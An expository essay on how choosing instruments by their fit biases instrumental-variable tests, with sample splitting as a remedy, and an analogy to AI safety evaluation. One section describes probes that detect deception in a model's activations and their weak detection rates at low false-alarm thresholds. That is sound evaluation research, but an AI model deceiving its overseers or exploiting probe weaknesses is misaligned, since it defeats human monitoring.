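# Choosing instruments before testing, and whether sample splitting or Sup tests correct the resulting bias in AI safety evaluations

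## Instrumental variables, many candidate instruments, and evaluation scores

Post-selection bias is the error that enters an estimate or a test when a researcher uses the same data to decide what to test and then to run the test. Econometricians have studied it in instrumental-variable (IV) regression, a method for estimating causal effects from non-experimental data. AI safety evaluators make a similar choice when they decide which test questions, scores or detectors to report. The econometric research is much more developed, so it comes first.

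### One equation and its instruments

Take the effect of schooling on pay. Let y be the logarithm of a worker's wage and x the worker's years of schooling, and suppose that

y = βx + e.

The coefficient β is the effect of one more year of school. The structural error e contains everything else that affects wages, such as ability, family connections and luck. If able people also tend to stay in school longer, x and e rise together, and an ordinary regression of y on x gives an estimate of β that includes some of the effect of ability, however large the sample. Econometricians call this correlation between a regressor and the structural error endogeneity.

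An instrument z is a further variable that shifts x but has no connection with e. It enters through a second equation, the first stage:

x = π′z + v.

Here z may be a list of K instruments, π is the matching list of K coefficients, and v is the part of schooling that the instruments leave unexplained. Since z is uncorrelated with e, any correlation between x and e must come through v, so endogeneity in this model is a correlation between e and v. An instrument must be uncorrelated with e (exogeneity, which is what "valid" means below) and must help to predict x (relevance, meaning that its coefficient in π is not zero). Researchers can check relevance in the data, but they have to defend exogeneity mostly by argument because they cannot observe e. The approach is called "single-equation" because the researcher specifies one structural relation and does not model the rest of the system.

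In the best-known example, Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger (1991) used quarter of birth as an instrument for schooling. American law keeps pupils in school until a certain age, but children typically start in September, when some are older than others (Mikusheva and Sun, 2023, *Weak Identification with Many Instruments*). Season of birth therefore affects how much schooling the law requires, and presumably has little to do with a child's talents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people born late in the year get 0.1 more years of school and earn 1% more. Dividing the wage gap by the schooling gap gives a return of 10% per year of school. With one instrument and one endogenous regressor, the usual IV estimators all reduce to this ratio (Andrews, Stock and Sun, 2019, *Weak Instruments in IV Regression*).

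With several instruments, the standard method is two-stage least squares. The researcher first regresses x on all the instruments and keeps the prediction x̂ = π̂′z, where π̂ is the estimate of π, then regresses y on x̂. The first stage in effect combines the K instruments into one, with weights estimated from the data.

A ratio is fragile when its denominator is close to zero. If sampling noise had turned the schooling gap of 0.1 years into 0.02, the same 1% wage gap would have implied a return of 50% per year. This is the trouble behind weak identification, the situation in which the instruments explain so little of the regressor that the usual normal approximations fail. The classical gauge is the concentration parameter,

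π′Z′Zπ / σᵥ²,

where Z stacks the instruments for all N observations and σᵥ² is the variance of v. The numerator measures the variation in x that the instruments account for, so the whole is a signal-to-noise ratio for the first stage. In practice researchers look at the first-stage F-statistic, which tests whether π is zero, and take a value below 10 as a warning.

That rule suits a small number of instruments. When there are many, the relevant measure is the concentration parameter divided by the square root of K. Mikusheva and Sun (2020), in *Inference with Many Weak Instruments*, proved that if this ratio stays bounded as the sample grows, no test can reliably tell one value of β from another, even with well-behaved errors. The required concentration parameter grows with the square root of K because π is unknown. A researcher with good reason to believe that only a few instruments matter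 can manage with a smaller concentration parameter. Otherwise, each added instrument has to contribute enough information to offset the extra unknown coefficient.

### Testing a value of β

Much of what follows concerns tests of a null hypothesis of the form β = β₀, such as that a year of school raises wages by 10%. The size of a test is the probability that it rejects a null hypothesis that is true. Researchers usually aim for a size of 5%, called the nominal size, but the actual size can be quite different. Power is the probability of rejecting a null hypothesis that is false. Both matter, because a test that never rejects would never reject a true null hypothesis but would have no power.

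Weak instruments can severely distort a test's size. Andrews, Stock and Sun ran simulations modelled on IV regressions published in the *American Economic Review* from 2014 to 2018. In some simulations with a low first-stage F-statistic, an ordinary t-test with a nominal size of 5% rejected the true β more than 30% of the time. Most of the distortion disappeared where the average F-statistic exceeded 10.

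Researchers can also use a test to build a confidence set, through a procedure called test inversion. They test each value β₀ on a grid of possible values and keep those that the test does not reject. The true β is one of the candidates, and a test with a size of 5% rejects it only 5% of the time, so the confidence set contains it with probability 95%. If the test rejects true values too often, the confidence set misses the true β too often, and it will usually look more precise than it should.

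Theodore Anderson and Herman Rubin found in 1949 a way to test β₀ that does not depend on the first stage at all. For any proposed β₀ the researcher can compute the error that it implies,

e(β₀) = y − β₀x.

If β₀ is the true value, this is exactly e, and valid instruments are uncorrelated with it. If β₀ is wrong, then e(β₀) = e + (β − β₀)x. The extra term contains x, x contains π′z, and so the implied error is correlated with any relevant instrument. The Anderson-Rubin test therefore asks whether the instruments are correlated with e(β₀) in the sample. It combines all K correlations in one weighted sum of squares and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with K degrees of freedom. (The Sup Score test, a later relative, uses only the largest correlation.)

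The test has the correct size even when π is small. Weak instruments do reduce its power, because a wrong β₀ then produces only a weak correlation between the instruments and the implied error. As a result, with a single instrument the confidence set may be an ordinary interval, the whole real line, or the line with a gap in the middle. Andrews and colleagues explain that the set cannot always be bounded, because it must cover every possible value of β 95% of the time, and if π is zero the data carry no information about β. With more instruments than the equation needs, the set can also be empty. Then no value of β makes all the instruments uncorrelated with the implied error, which suggests that some instrument is invalid or that the effect varies from person to person.

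This protection lengthens confidence intervals only modestly when instruments are strong. Among 34 published regressions with one instrument, Andrews and colleagues found two with unbounded Anderson-Rubin sets. In the other 32, the sets were on average 56.5% longer than the conventional intervals, but only 0.04% longer in those with a reported F-statistic above 50.

The test still relies entirely on exogeneity. It also needs K to be small relative to the sample size, because the chi-squared approximation gets worse as K grows. In many applications, K is large.

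### Where hundreds of instruments come from

Quarter of birth is one variable, but the schooling laws differ by state, and their effect may also differ by birth year. To capture this, Angrist and Krueger multiplied indicators for quarter of birth by indicators for year of birth, which gave 30 instruments. Adding the combinations of quarter and state of birth brings the number to 180, and using the full three-way combinations of quarter, year and state brings it to 1,530. All of these instruments are valid if season of birth is as good as random.

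Adding instruments made an estimate of the return to schooling less precise. Mikusheva and Sun used data on 329,509 men from the 1980 census and an estimator designed for many instruments. With 180 instruments, the 95% interval for the return to a year of school was 6.6% to 13.2%. With 1,530, it widened to 2.4% to 12.1%. Most of the additional instruments evidently carried little information.

Other designs also produce many candidate instruments. When courts assign criminal cases to judges at random, a researcher can estimate the effect of prison on reoffending by using an indicator for each judge as an instrument, since some judges are stricter than others. Each judge can hear only a limited number of cases, so the number of instruments grows with the number of cases.

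Macroeconomics has the most extreme supply. The New Keynesian Phillips curve relates inflation to economic activity and to what people expect inflation to be. Dovì (2021), in *Inference on the New Keynesian Phillips Curve with Very Many Instrumental Variables*, uses the common "hybrid" form. With pₜ for inflation in period t, it reads

pₜ = c + λsₜ + γ_f Eₜ(pₜ₊₁) + γ_b pₜ₋₁ + uₜ.

Here c is a constant, and sₜ is the cost pressure on firms, which economists often proxy by labour's share of income or by the gap between actual and potential output. The strength of its effect is λ. Eₜ(pₜ₊₁) is the inflation that people in period t expect for the next period, and its weight is γ_f. Past inflation, pₜ₋₁, has weight γ_b, and uₜ is a shock, such as a sudden rise in costs.

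Econometricians cannot observe expected inflation, so they use next period's actual inflation, pₜ₊₁, in its place. The difference between the two, people's forecast mistake, then becomes part of the error term, which is now uₜ − γ_f(pₜ₊₁ − Eₜ(pₜ₊₁)). The regressor pₜ₊₁ contains the same mistake, so it is endogenous. The assumption of rational expectations provides instruments, because it implies that people use all the information they have and that nothing already known can predict their mistakes. If last period's information cannot predict the shock uₜ either, every variable observed by period t − 1 is uncorrelated with the whole error term. Valid instruments then include last period's interest rate, the oil price a year ago, and earlier values of any other recorded series.

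According to Mikusheva's lecture slides, *Many Weak Instruments*, Jordi Galí and Mark Gertler, who introduced the hybrid Phillips curve in 1999, used four past values of each of six variables, for a total of 24 instruments. Dovì assembles 359 instruments for a sample of 179 observations. Valid instruments are easy to find here, but relevant ones are scarce because inflation is hard to forecast. *Many Weak Instruments in Time Series Econometrics* (Mikusheva, 2021) describes the Phillips curve as a standard case of weak identification, in which seemingly harmless changes of specification move the estimates a long way.

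With 359 instruments and 179 observations, an ordinary least-squares first stage is impossible. A common rule of thumb for the older methods keeps the number of instruments near the cube root of the number of observations, which here is between five and six. A researcher using those methods therefore has to discard nearly all the candidates. Dovì notes that most published studies give no explicit reason for the few they keep.

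### Benchmark scores and probes

Evaluators usually test a language model with a benchmark, a fixed set of items that they give to the model and score one by one. In a safety benchmark, the items might be harmful requests, with a score of 1 for each refusal and 0 for each answer. The benchmark score is the average of the item scores.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treated such averages as sample means. This assumes that the n items are drawn at random from a much larger population of questions that the evaluator could have asked. The standard error of the score is then the standard deviation of the item scores divided by √n, which is about √(s(1 − s)/n) for items scored 0 or 1, where s is the average. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If a model refuses 80% of 1,600 harmful requests, the standard error is one percentage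 point and the interval runs from about 78% to 82%.

Even without selection, the formula can be unreliable when items are grouped or the benchmark is small. Items often come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, and these carry less information than the same number of independent items. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with 9,622 questions, Miller found that allowing for the groups roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. For small benchmarks, *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites work by Bowyer and colleagues, who found that intervals of this kind are unreliable with a few hundred items or fewer.

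The right interval also depends on the estimand, the quantity that the reported number is meant to estimate. NIST's *New Report* (2026), an announcement from the US standards agency, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The simple interval above suits generalized accuracy but is too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

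Some safety evaluations examine a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, instead of scoring its answers. A probe is a simple classifier trained on these activations to detect a property such as deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on pairs of examples. In each pair, the model's response was the same factual statement, but it followed an instruction to be honest in one example and an instruction to be deceptive in the other. The researchers recorded the activations at one layer of the model and fitted a logistic regression to predict which instruction the model had been given. The probe gives each new response a score, which is higher when the activations look more like those of the deceptive examples.

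Papers usually summarize a probe's quality by its AUROC (or AUC), the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen deceptive response a higher number than a randomly chosen honest one. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The standard probe that Natarajan and colleagues started from had an AUROC of 0.374 on one part of MASK, a benchmark of whether models stay truthful under pressure to lie, so it gave the honest response the higher number more often than not.

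A high AUROC is not enough to show that a probe is useful as an alarm, because an alarm also needs a threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026), a study of deception by AI agents that use tools, reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification. The probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it was set to wrongly flag 1%.

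Candidate instruments are as plentiful in AI safety evaluations as past values are in macroeconomics. A probe depends on the wording of the two instructions, the facts in the training examples, the layer, and the words over which the researcher averages the activations. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes using different combinations of these choices. Benchmarks also have many subsets of items and several ways to score them, and a published evaluation may show only one subset and scoring method.

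In both instrumental variables estimation and AI safety evaluation, a nominal size of 5% and a 95% interval assume that the researcher chose the instruments, benchmark items or probe without looking at how they performed in the data at hand. The question in both fields is how accurate those percentages remain when the researcher made the choice based on that performance. Theorems from one field do not automatically hold in the other, because a benchmark item is not an instrument and a probe does not have to be excluded from a structural equation.

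## How choosing instruments by their fit makes them invalid

The bias is easiest to see when every candidate instrument is valid but none is relevant, so that π = 0 and the first stage reduces to x = v. In any finite sample, each candidate still has some chance correlation with x, and a researcher who picks the one that fits x best picks the one with the largest chance correlation with v. Since x is endogenous, v is correlated with e, so the chosen instrument tends to be correlated with e in the sample as well. Dovì uses this case to explain how selection undoes exogeneity. Although every candidate is uncorrelated with e in the population, an instrument is correlated with e conditional on having been chosen for its fit.

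### The best of 200 irrelevant instruments

A short calculation shows how much damage this does. Let ρ be the correlation between e and v, and measure both errors in units of their own standard deviations. Then

e = ρv + √(1 − ρ²)w,

where w is the part of e that has nothing to do with v. Take 200 candidate instruments that are independent of one another and of both errors, and scale each to have mean 0 and variance 1. For candidate j, in a sample of n observations, compute

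aⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼvᵢ / √n and bⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼeᵢ / √n.

When n is large, aⱼ and bⱼ both behave like draws from a standard normal distribution. aⱼ is in effect candidate j's first-stage t-statistic, so it measures how well the candidate seems to fit x. When j is the only instrument, an Anderson-Rubin test of the true β is based on bⱼ, because the implied error at the true β is e itself. At a nominal size of 10%, the test rejects when bⱼ is above 1.645 or below −1.645.

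Substituting the formula for e into bⱼ gives

bⱼ = ρaⱼ + √(1 − ρ²)cⱼ,

where cⱼ is the same sum computed with w. It is standard normal and independent of all the a's. If the researcher settled on candidate j before seeing the data, bⱼ is standard normal too, and the test rejects the true β 10% of the time, as it should. If the researcher picks the candidate whose aⱼ is largest in absolute value, the statistic becomes

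ρM + √(1 − ρ²)N.

Here M is whichever of 200 standard normals has the largest absolute value, with its sign kept. N is still standard normal, because the search did not use the c's.

The average absolute value of M is about 2.97. With ρ = 0.5, this shifts the statistic about 1.49 away from zero, in either direction, and the 10% test rejects the true β in about 43% of samples. Even with only ten candidates, the rejection rate is about 22%, still well above 10%.

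More data would not help, because the formula does not depend on the sample size, n. A larger sample makes the chance correlations smaller, but it also lets the test detect smaller ones, so the two effects cancel.

The rejection rate depends heavily on ρ. With ρ = 0 the statistic is N, and the researcher can search through any number of candidates without affecting the test. (In that case x is not endogenous, and an ordinary regression would have been enough.) With ρ = 0.8 the rejection rate is about 86%. Angrist and Kolesár (2021), in *One Instrument to Rule Them All*, estimated ρ in three well-known studies, which covered schooling and pay, family size and mothers' work, and class size and test scores. No estimate exceeded 0.47 in absolute value. For schooling they found 0.043 among men born in the 1920s and −0.175 among men born in the 1930s. With ρ at 0.175 or −0.175, the best of 200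 irrelevant instruments would lead a 10% test to reject about 14% of the time, a fairly mild distortion compared with the 43% in applications where endogeneity is severe.

The errors also have a direction. Consider the false value β₀ = β + ρ, which is where an ordinary regression of y on x ends up in this example. The error that it implies is

y − (β + ρ)x = e − ρv = √(1 − ρ²)w.

This is unrelated to v, so it is also unrelated to the search. The test therefore keeps the false value in 90% of samples but the true value in only 57%. A researcher who used instruments to avoid the bias of ordinary regression will tend to get a confidence set that agrees with ordinary regression. That agreement can look reassuring because, as Angrist and Kolesár point out, researchers hope that when the two estimates are close, the ordinary one had little bias.

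Tests that are robust to weak instruments, such as the Anderson-Rubin test, have the same problem. They remain valid when instruments are weak, but they still require the instruments to be exogenous, and choosing instruments by their fit undermines exogeneity.

Strong instruments reduce the problem. If one candidate has a true coefficient ten standard errors from zero and the rest are irrelevant, the researcher will choose that candidate in almost every sample. The choice then hardly depends on chance correlations in the sample, so the test keeps its nominal size. When the true coefficients are smaller but nonzero, the researcher chooses an instrument partly because of its real first-stage effect and partly by chance, and the chance part makes the instrument somewhat correlated with e.

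### The same bias without any selection

Two-stage least squares has a related bias even when the researcher keeps every instrument. With n observations and K instruments, its first-stage prediction for observation i is

x̂ᵢ = π′zᵢ + v′Z(Z′Z)⁻¹zᵢ.

The term π′zᵢ is the exogenous variation that the researcher wants. The other term is the error in estimating π, and it contains v. Mikusheva and Sun derive how strongly this estimation error is related to e, a result that they trace to Bekker (1994). If the errors have constant variance,

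E[(1/n) Σᵢ (x̂ᵢ − π′zᵢ)eᵢ] = (K/n)σₑᵥ,

where σₑᵥ is the covariance of e and v.

The sum multiplies every v in the sample by every e, with weights from the n × n matrix Z(Z′Z)⁻¹Z′. The v of one observation is unrelated to the e of another, so those products average zero, while the product of an observation's own v and e averages σₑᵥ. The weights on these own products lie on the diagonal of the matrix and add up to K. Each additional instrument therefore adds the same amount of endogeneity, σₑᵥ, whether or not it is relevant. When K = n, the first stage fits perfectly, x̂ equals x, and two-stage least squares is identical to ordinary least squares.

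In the study of schooling, the bias depends on how K/n compares with the share of the variation in schooling that quarter of birth explains. Both are very small, with K/n at about 0.05% (180 instruments for 329,509 men). In the formula for the estimator, overfitting adds Kσₑᵥ to the numerator and Kσᵥ² to the denominator, which also contains the explained variation π′Z′Zπ. The resulting bias is roughly the bias of ordinary least squares divided by the first-stage F-statistic. Mikusheva and Sun report an F-statistic of 2.4 with 180 instruments and 1.3 with 1,530, so by this approximation two-stage least squares retains about 42% and 77% of the ordinary bias, respectively. Their two-stage least squares estimates of the return to a year of school are 8.3% and 6.3%, compared with 9.9% and 7.2% from an estimator designed to avoid the overfitting.

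John Bound and colleagues demonstrated this in 1995 by replacing the real quarters of birth with randomly generated ones, as Alan Krueger had suggested. According to Angrist and Kolesár, two-stage least squares with 180 of these fake instruments produced estimates and standard errors much like the original ones, so nothing in the output showed that the instruments contained no information.

The K/n formula can also be used to measure how much overfitting a search causes. For the best of 200 irrelevant instruments, the expected covariance between the estimated instrument and e is σₑᵥ/n times the average of M², which is about 9. For a single instrument chosen in advance, the multiplier is 1. Selecting the best of 200 instruments therefore overfits the first stage about as much as using nine instruments without selection, although the published regression would show only one.

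Methods that select instruments and estimate their coefficients in one step have no such simple formula, but Mikusheva argues that much the same logic applies. Among candidates with similar explanatory power, the method is more likely to select those that happen to be most correlated with the endogenous part of x, because they improve the fit. The more flexible the method, the more of v it can fit.

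### A simulated Phillips curve

Real searches are more complicated than the example with 200 independent candidates. Economic series depend on their own past, candidates can be slightly relevant, and there may be more than one endogenous regressor. Dovì built a simulation with all these features by adapting the New Keynesian Phillips curve simulations of Mavroeidis, Plagborg-Møller and Stock (2014). In their simulations, the econometrician knew which instruments were relevant but used methods that fail when instruments are weak. Dovì's simulated econometrician uses only robust methods but has to find the relevant instruments.

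The artificial economy runs for 100 periods. Inflation, the cost pressure on firms and a hidden factor evolve together, with λ set to 0.05 and γ_f to 0.8. The econometrician sees inflation, cost pressure and 200 other series, each a noisy measure of the hidden factor. Last period's values of all these series are valid instruments. Dovì tried three values for each of three coefficients that govern how predictable the economy is, which makes 27 versions. The 200 extra series are irrelevant in nine versions and carry some information in the other 18.

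In each version the econometrician selects four instruments by one of three procedures. Random selection doesn't use the data. "Crude thresholding" takes the two candidates with the highest sample correlation with each of the two endogenous regressors. The third procedure uses Lasso, a regression that penalizes the absolute size of its coefficients and so sets many to exactly zero. Dovì set the penalty so that Lasso kept two candidates for each regressor. For comparison, an "oracle" uses last period's inflation, cost pressure and hidden factor, which contain all the relevant information.

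The econometrician then tests the true values of λ and γ_f with the S statistic of Stock and Wright (2000), a version of the Anderson-Rubin test that allows for dependence over time. The nominal size is 10%, with 1,000 simulated samples per version. The table shows the lowest and highest rejection rates across the 27 versions. The last column applies a further check, explained below.

| Choice of instruments | Rejects the true values | Rejects them after passing the exogeneity check |
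|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 3.5–8.7% | 2.6–7.2% |
| Random | 10.0–13.5% | 9.3–12.4% |
| Lasso | 17.9–23.0% | 8.8–18.9% |
| Crude thresholding | 35.9–44.5% | 15.0–29.2% |

Of these methods, thresholding is the closest to picking the best of 200, and it does about as badly as the calculation with ρ = 0.5 would suggest, though the two set-ups differ too much for the match to mean much. The distortion persisted even when identification was stronger. Thresholding rejected the true values 44.5% of the time with no identification at all, and 39.1% of the time in the version with the strongest observed first stage, where the concentration parameter was 52. Dovì adds that more powerful robust tests gave qualitatively similar results.

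These false rejections can be mistaken for precision. Dovì also tested many false values of λ and γ_f in one version of the economy. Random selection had essentially no power. Thresholding and Lasso rejected some false values more often than the oracle did. No selection procedure can extract more information than the oracle has when both use the same test, so the extra rejections must be spurious. In an application, they would appear as a small confidence set.

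A test of overidentifying restrictions, which checks whether any parameter values make all the selected instruments uncorrelated with the implied error, catches only part of the problem. In Dovì's last column, a rejection counts only if the instruments first pass this test. This requirement roughly halves the distortion from thresholding but leaves it well above 10%. The earlier algebra suggests that the test misses so much because all the instruments selected for their chance correlation with v look exogenous at the same false value, β + ρ.

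Dovì considers this two-step procedure conservative because it assumes that the econometrician gives up when the instruments fail the test. In practice, the econometrician would probably try other instruments, which could make the bias worse.

According to the paper, Lasso followed by this check "appears to control for size". But in the paper's table, the rate is above 10% in 23 of the 27 versions, averages 12.0%, and reaches 18.9% in one. Random selection without any check averages 11.7%, which Dovì counts as correct size, so some of the excess probably comes from using an approximation with only 100 periods. However, random selection never exceeds 13.5%. The check brings Lasso close to the nominal size in most versions but does not guarantee it.

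It is harder to establish whether published studies have this bias. Dovì ran the same procedures on US data from 1974 to 2018 and compared the results with those from four traditional instruments: two past values of labour's share of income and two of inflation. Thresholding picked the same two values of the labour share, along with past service prices and past hourly earnings in manufacturing. The two sets of instruments also gave similar confidence sets, which Dovì takes as a sign that the confidence sets in earlier studies probably missed the true values more often than those studies reported. This evidence is at best suggestive, because only two of the four instruments match, and an economist could have chosen recent values of the labour share on theoretical grounds without looking at correlations.

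Many studies justify their instruments by citing earlier studies that used them. This gives little protection against bias if those instruments were first chosen by fit, because studies of US inflation use the same few series, often over overlapping years.

### Screening on the first-stage F-statistic

A researcher with only one instrument can still select on fit by going ahead only when the first-stage F-statistic is above 10. In their sample from the *American Economic Review*, Andrews and colleagues found an unusual number of published F-statistics just above that threshold, as one would expect if researchers or journals were dropping results below it. Andrews and colleagues warn that such screening can bias published estimates and distort the size of published tests, a point Nelson and colleagues made in 1998.

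Angrist and Kolesár give a formula that shows how this happens. Let t₁ be the first-stage t-statistic of a single instrument, so that F = t₁², and let E[t₁] be its expected value. Among samples with a given t₁, the average error of the IV estimate is

(bias of ordinary least squares) × (t₁ − E[t₁]) / t₁.

The "bias of ordinary least squares" here means its bias when the instrument is weak. Suppose that E[t₁] = 2. The estimate has no bias on average across samples in which t₁ equals 2. But a sample passes the screen only if t₁ is at least 3.16 (leaving aside the very rare samples below −3.16), where the formula gives 37% of the ordinary least squares bias. This share rises as t₁ rises. The screen therefore discards samples in which t₁ is close to its expected value and keeps those in which it is well above that value by chance, because the instrument happens to be correlated with v and therefore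 with e. If E[t₁] = 0, the share is 1 for every t₁, so the estimate has the full ordinary least squares bias, as in the example with 200 irrelevant candidates.

Even mild screening can increase bias. Angrist and Kolesár calculate that when E[t₁] = 2, screening on t₁ with any cutoff above 0.38 gives a larger median bias than using every sample. The usual threshold does little harm only when the instrument is strong enough to pass it almost every time.

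Screening on the sign of the first stage does help. Researchers often know from theory what this sign should be, as with quarter of birth and schooling. Angrist and Kolesár prove that among all rules of the form t₁ > c, the median bias is smallest at c = 0, where the researcher discards a sample only if the estimated sign is wrong. This rule roughly halves the median bias and leaves the coverage of ordinary confidence intervals almost unchanged. It works because a negative t₁ makes the fraction in the formula above larger than 1, so the discarded samples are the ones with more bias than ordinary least squares. Whether selection on the data is harmful therefore depends on whether the rule favours samples with large errors.

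Angrist and Kolesár also worry little about single instruments in general. If the researcher does not screen the instrument, an ordinary t-test with a nominal size of 5% rejects a true null hypothesis less than 10% of the time whenever ρ is below 0.76 in absolute value, however weak the instrument. A weak instrument biases the estimate, but it also increases the standard error, so the confidence interval usually still covers the true value. Two-stage least squares with many weak instruments lacks this protection because its standard errors stay small.

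The NBER lecture slides *Robust Inference with Weak Instruments* (2018) recommend confidence sets that are robust to weak instruments, partly because they make screening unnecessary. Researchers who use them avoid pretesting bias and can keep valid instruments that are weak. But they avoid the bias only if they report the robust set whatever the F-statistic is. If an irrelevant instrument has passed the F > 10 screen and ρ = 0.5, the earlier formula implies that a 10% Anderson-Rubin test rejects the true β about 53% of the time. A single irrelevant instrument passes the screen in only about one sample in 640. With 200 such candidates, however, at least one passes in about 27% of samples, so a researcher who searches for an instrument and then cites its F-statistic as evidence of strength gains little protection.

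### Machine-learned first stages

The first stage is a prediction problem, so machine learning seems suited to it. A method such as Lasso could search hundreds of candidate instruments and keep the useful ones, with a penalty to prevent overfitting. Theory supports this when a few instruments account for nearly all of the predictable variation in x, but the simulation results are less encouraging when the signal is weak or spread over many instruments.

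Hansen and Kozbur (2014) studied such cases. According to Mikusheva, their simulations showed that neither Lasso nor ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without setting any to zero, could recover a weak first-stage signal well. The results were still unimpressive when they combined Lasso with a correction that removes the estimator's diagonal terms, which are the products of each observation's own v and e that produce the K/n bias.

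In the example with 200 candidates, the overfitting from the best instrument was about nine times that from an instrument fixed in advance. The diagonal terms account for roughly a ninth of this overfitting. The rest comes from products of different observations' errors, which would average zero for a fixed instrument but don't when the researcher has used the whole sample to pick the best one. Deleting the diagonal therefore removes the bias from estimating coefficients but leaves most of the bias from selection.

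In *Machine Labor*, Angrist and Frandsen (2022) tested two machine learning methods for the first stage, Lasso and random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Their simulations were closely modelled on two real applications. One estimated the return to schooling, using instruments based on quarter of birth. The other estimated the effect of a film's opening-weekend audience on its later sales, using instruments based on the weather. As Mikusheva and Sun summarize the results, the biases in almost all cases were comparable to those of ordinary and two-stage least squares, with little gain in precision. The results also depended heavily on tuning choices such as the size of the Lasso penalty, and none of the standard choices was fully satisfactory.

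Angrist and Frandsen conclude that instrument selection can improve on two-stage least squares, but that split-sample estimators and limited information maximum likelihood (LIML), an older method less prone to this bias, do better. In their 2019 working paper, they attribute some of the poor results to pretest bias, which here is the bias from selecting instruments on the same data used for estimation.

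*Machine learning the first stage in 2SLS* (Lennon, Rubin and Waddell, 2025) reports a more favourable result for Lasso. Its three main designs have 100 valid instruments, a few with large coefficients and the rest with coefficients that decline towards zero. The instruments are strong as a group, and the true β is 1. The designs differ in how the strongest instruments are correlated with the others, and each was run 1,000 times. Average estimates were between 1.22 and 1.34 for ordinary least squares, and between 1.023 and 1.058 for two-stage least squares with all 100 instruments. "Post-Lasso", which uses Lasso only to choose the instruments and then runs ordinary two-stage least squares on them, came closer to the true value, at 1.013 to 1.026.

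This is compatible with the less favourable findings. When some instruments are strong, Lasso mostly selects them for their real effect on x, and dropping dozens of nearly useless ones reduces the K/n bias. That reduction can outweigh the harm from selection. LIML and the jackknife, which leaves out each observation in turn when estimating the first stage, still did better, with average estimates within 0.4% of the true value.

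Even a small average bias can make a test reject too often if it is large relative to the spread of the estimates. In the design where post-Lasso averaged 1.026, its estimates had a standard deviation of 0.044, so the bias was about 0.6 standard deviations. If the estimates are roughly normal and the reported standard errors match their spread, a 10% test would reject the true β about 16% of the time, compared with about 42% for two-stage least squares without selection in the same design.

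The other machine-learning methods did worse. With a random forest in the first stage, the average estimates were between 1.32 and 1.56, further from the truth than if the researcher had ignored endogeneity altogether. Lennon and colleagues explain this by splitting the error of the estimate into parts:

β̂ − β = [β·Cov(x̂, x − x̂) + Cov(x̂, e)] / Var(x̂).

Cov(x̂, x − x̂) is the covariance between the first-stage predictions and their errors. It is exactly zero when the first stage is a least-squares regression, but usually not for other methods. Cov(x̂, e) measures how much endogeneity remains in the predictions. Dividing by a small Var(x̂) magnifies both terms, and many machine-learning methods are designed to reduce this variance.

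In the design where the random forest did least badly, its average bias was 0.32, against 0.22 for ordinary least squares. The covariance between x and e was 0.15, and the forest's predictions kept 0.09 of it, which alone would have been an improvement on ordinary least squares. But the predictions also had a covariance of 0.06 with their own errors, and dividing by their small variance doubled the total. Lasso predictions used directly as x̂ had a milder version of the same problem, with average estimates up to 1.10. Post-Lasso avoids it because its first stage is an ordinary regression on the selected instruments.

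## Sample splitting

In all these cases, the errors in the observations that guide the choice of instrument also enter the test. Sample splitting separates the choice from the test by selecting the instrument on one part of the data and testing on another. Angrist and Krueger (1995), in *Split Sample Instrumental Variables*, proposed it to correct the bias of two-stage least squares. They randomly divided the sample into halves, estimated the first-stage coefficients π̂ in one half, and used them to compute the prediction x̂ = π̂′z for each observation in the other.

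Regressing y on x̂ in the second half gives an estimate that is biased towards zero instead of towards ordinary least squares. The prediction x̂ is a noisy measure of π′z, and noise in a regressor shrinks its coefficient. The shrinkage can be severe. With 180 instruments and a full-sample F-statistic of 2.4, as in the schooling data, a rough calculation puts the average estimate at only 41% of the true value. Angrist and Krueger therefore estimated the shrinkage and corrected for it. The slope from a regression of x on x̂ in the second half measures the shrinkage, and dividing by it gives

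β̂ = Σ x̂ᵢyᵢ / Σ x̂ᵢxᵢ,

with both sums over the second half. Here x̂ serves as a single instrument for x and no longer replaces it. The error of this estimate is Σ x̂ᵢeᵢ / Σ x̂ᵢxᵢ, so the covariance between predictions and their own errors, which did so much damage to the random forests of Lennon and colleagues, drops out.

Mikusheva extended the idea to any method of choosing or estimating the instrument, and added a test that is robust to weak instruments:

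1. Divide the observations at random into two parts, which need not be equal.
2. On part one, choose an instrument by any method, such as the highest correlation with x, Lasso or a random forest. The result is a rule f̂ that turns an observation's instrument values into one number.
3. Apply the rule to part two, which gives f̂ᵢ for each observation there.
4. For each candidate value β₀, compute the Anderson-Rubin statistic (Σ f̂ᵢ(yᵢ − β₀xᵢ))² / V̂ on part two, where V̂ estimates the variance of the sum in the numerator. Reject β₀ if the statistic exceeds the critical value of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is 3.84 for a 5% test.
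5. Report all the values of β₀ that the test does not reject.

Part two has one instrument for one endogenous regressor, so the model is just-identified. The Anderson-Rubin confidence set therefore always contains the estimate β̂ and is never empty. Mikusheva recommends reporting this set however strong the instrument is, because with one strong instrument the Anderson-Rubin test is asymptotically as efficient as the ordinary t-test. A researcher who prefers ordinary intervals can regress x on f̂ in part two, then report the ordinary interval if the F-statistic exceeds 10 and the Anderson-Rubin set otherwise. For a nominal size of 5%, this two-step procedure has an actual size below 15%.

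### Why any selection method will do

Once part one is fixed, f̂ is a fixed function of the instruments. An observation in part two is independent of part one, so its error still averages zero given its instruments, and

E[f̂ᵢeᵢ | part one] = E[f̂ᵢ E(eᵢ | zᵢ) | part one] = 0.

This argument holds however the researcher chose f̂. In the example with 200 irrelevant candidates, the researcher picks the candidate with the largest aⱼ in part one and computes bⱼ in part two. The search did not use part two's aⱼ, so bⱼ is standard normal there and a 10% test rejects the true β 10% of the time for every ρ. The test also rejects each false value only 10% of the time, because an irrelevant instrument is uncorrelated with every implied error. The confidence set is therefore unbounded in about 90% of samples, which is correct when the candidates carry no information.

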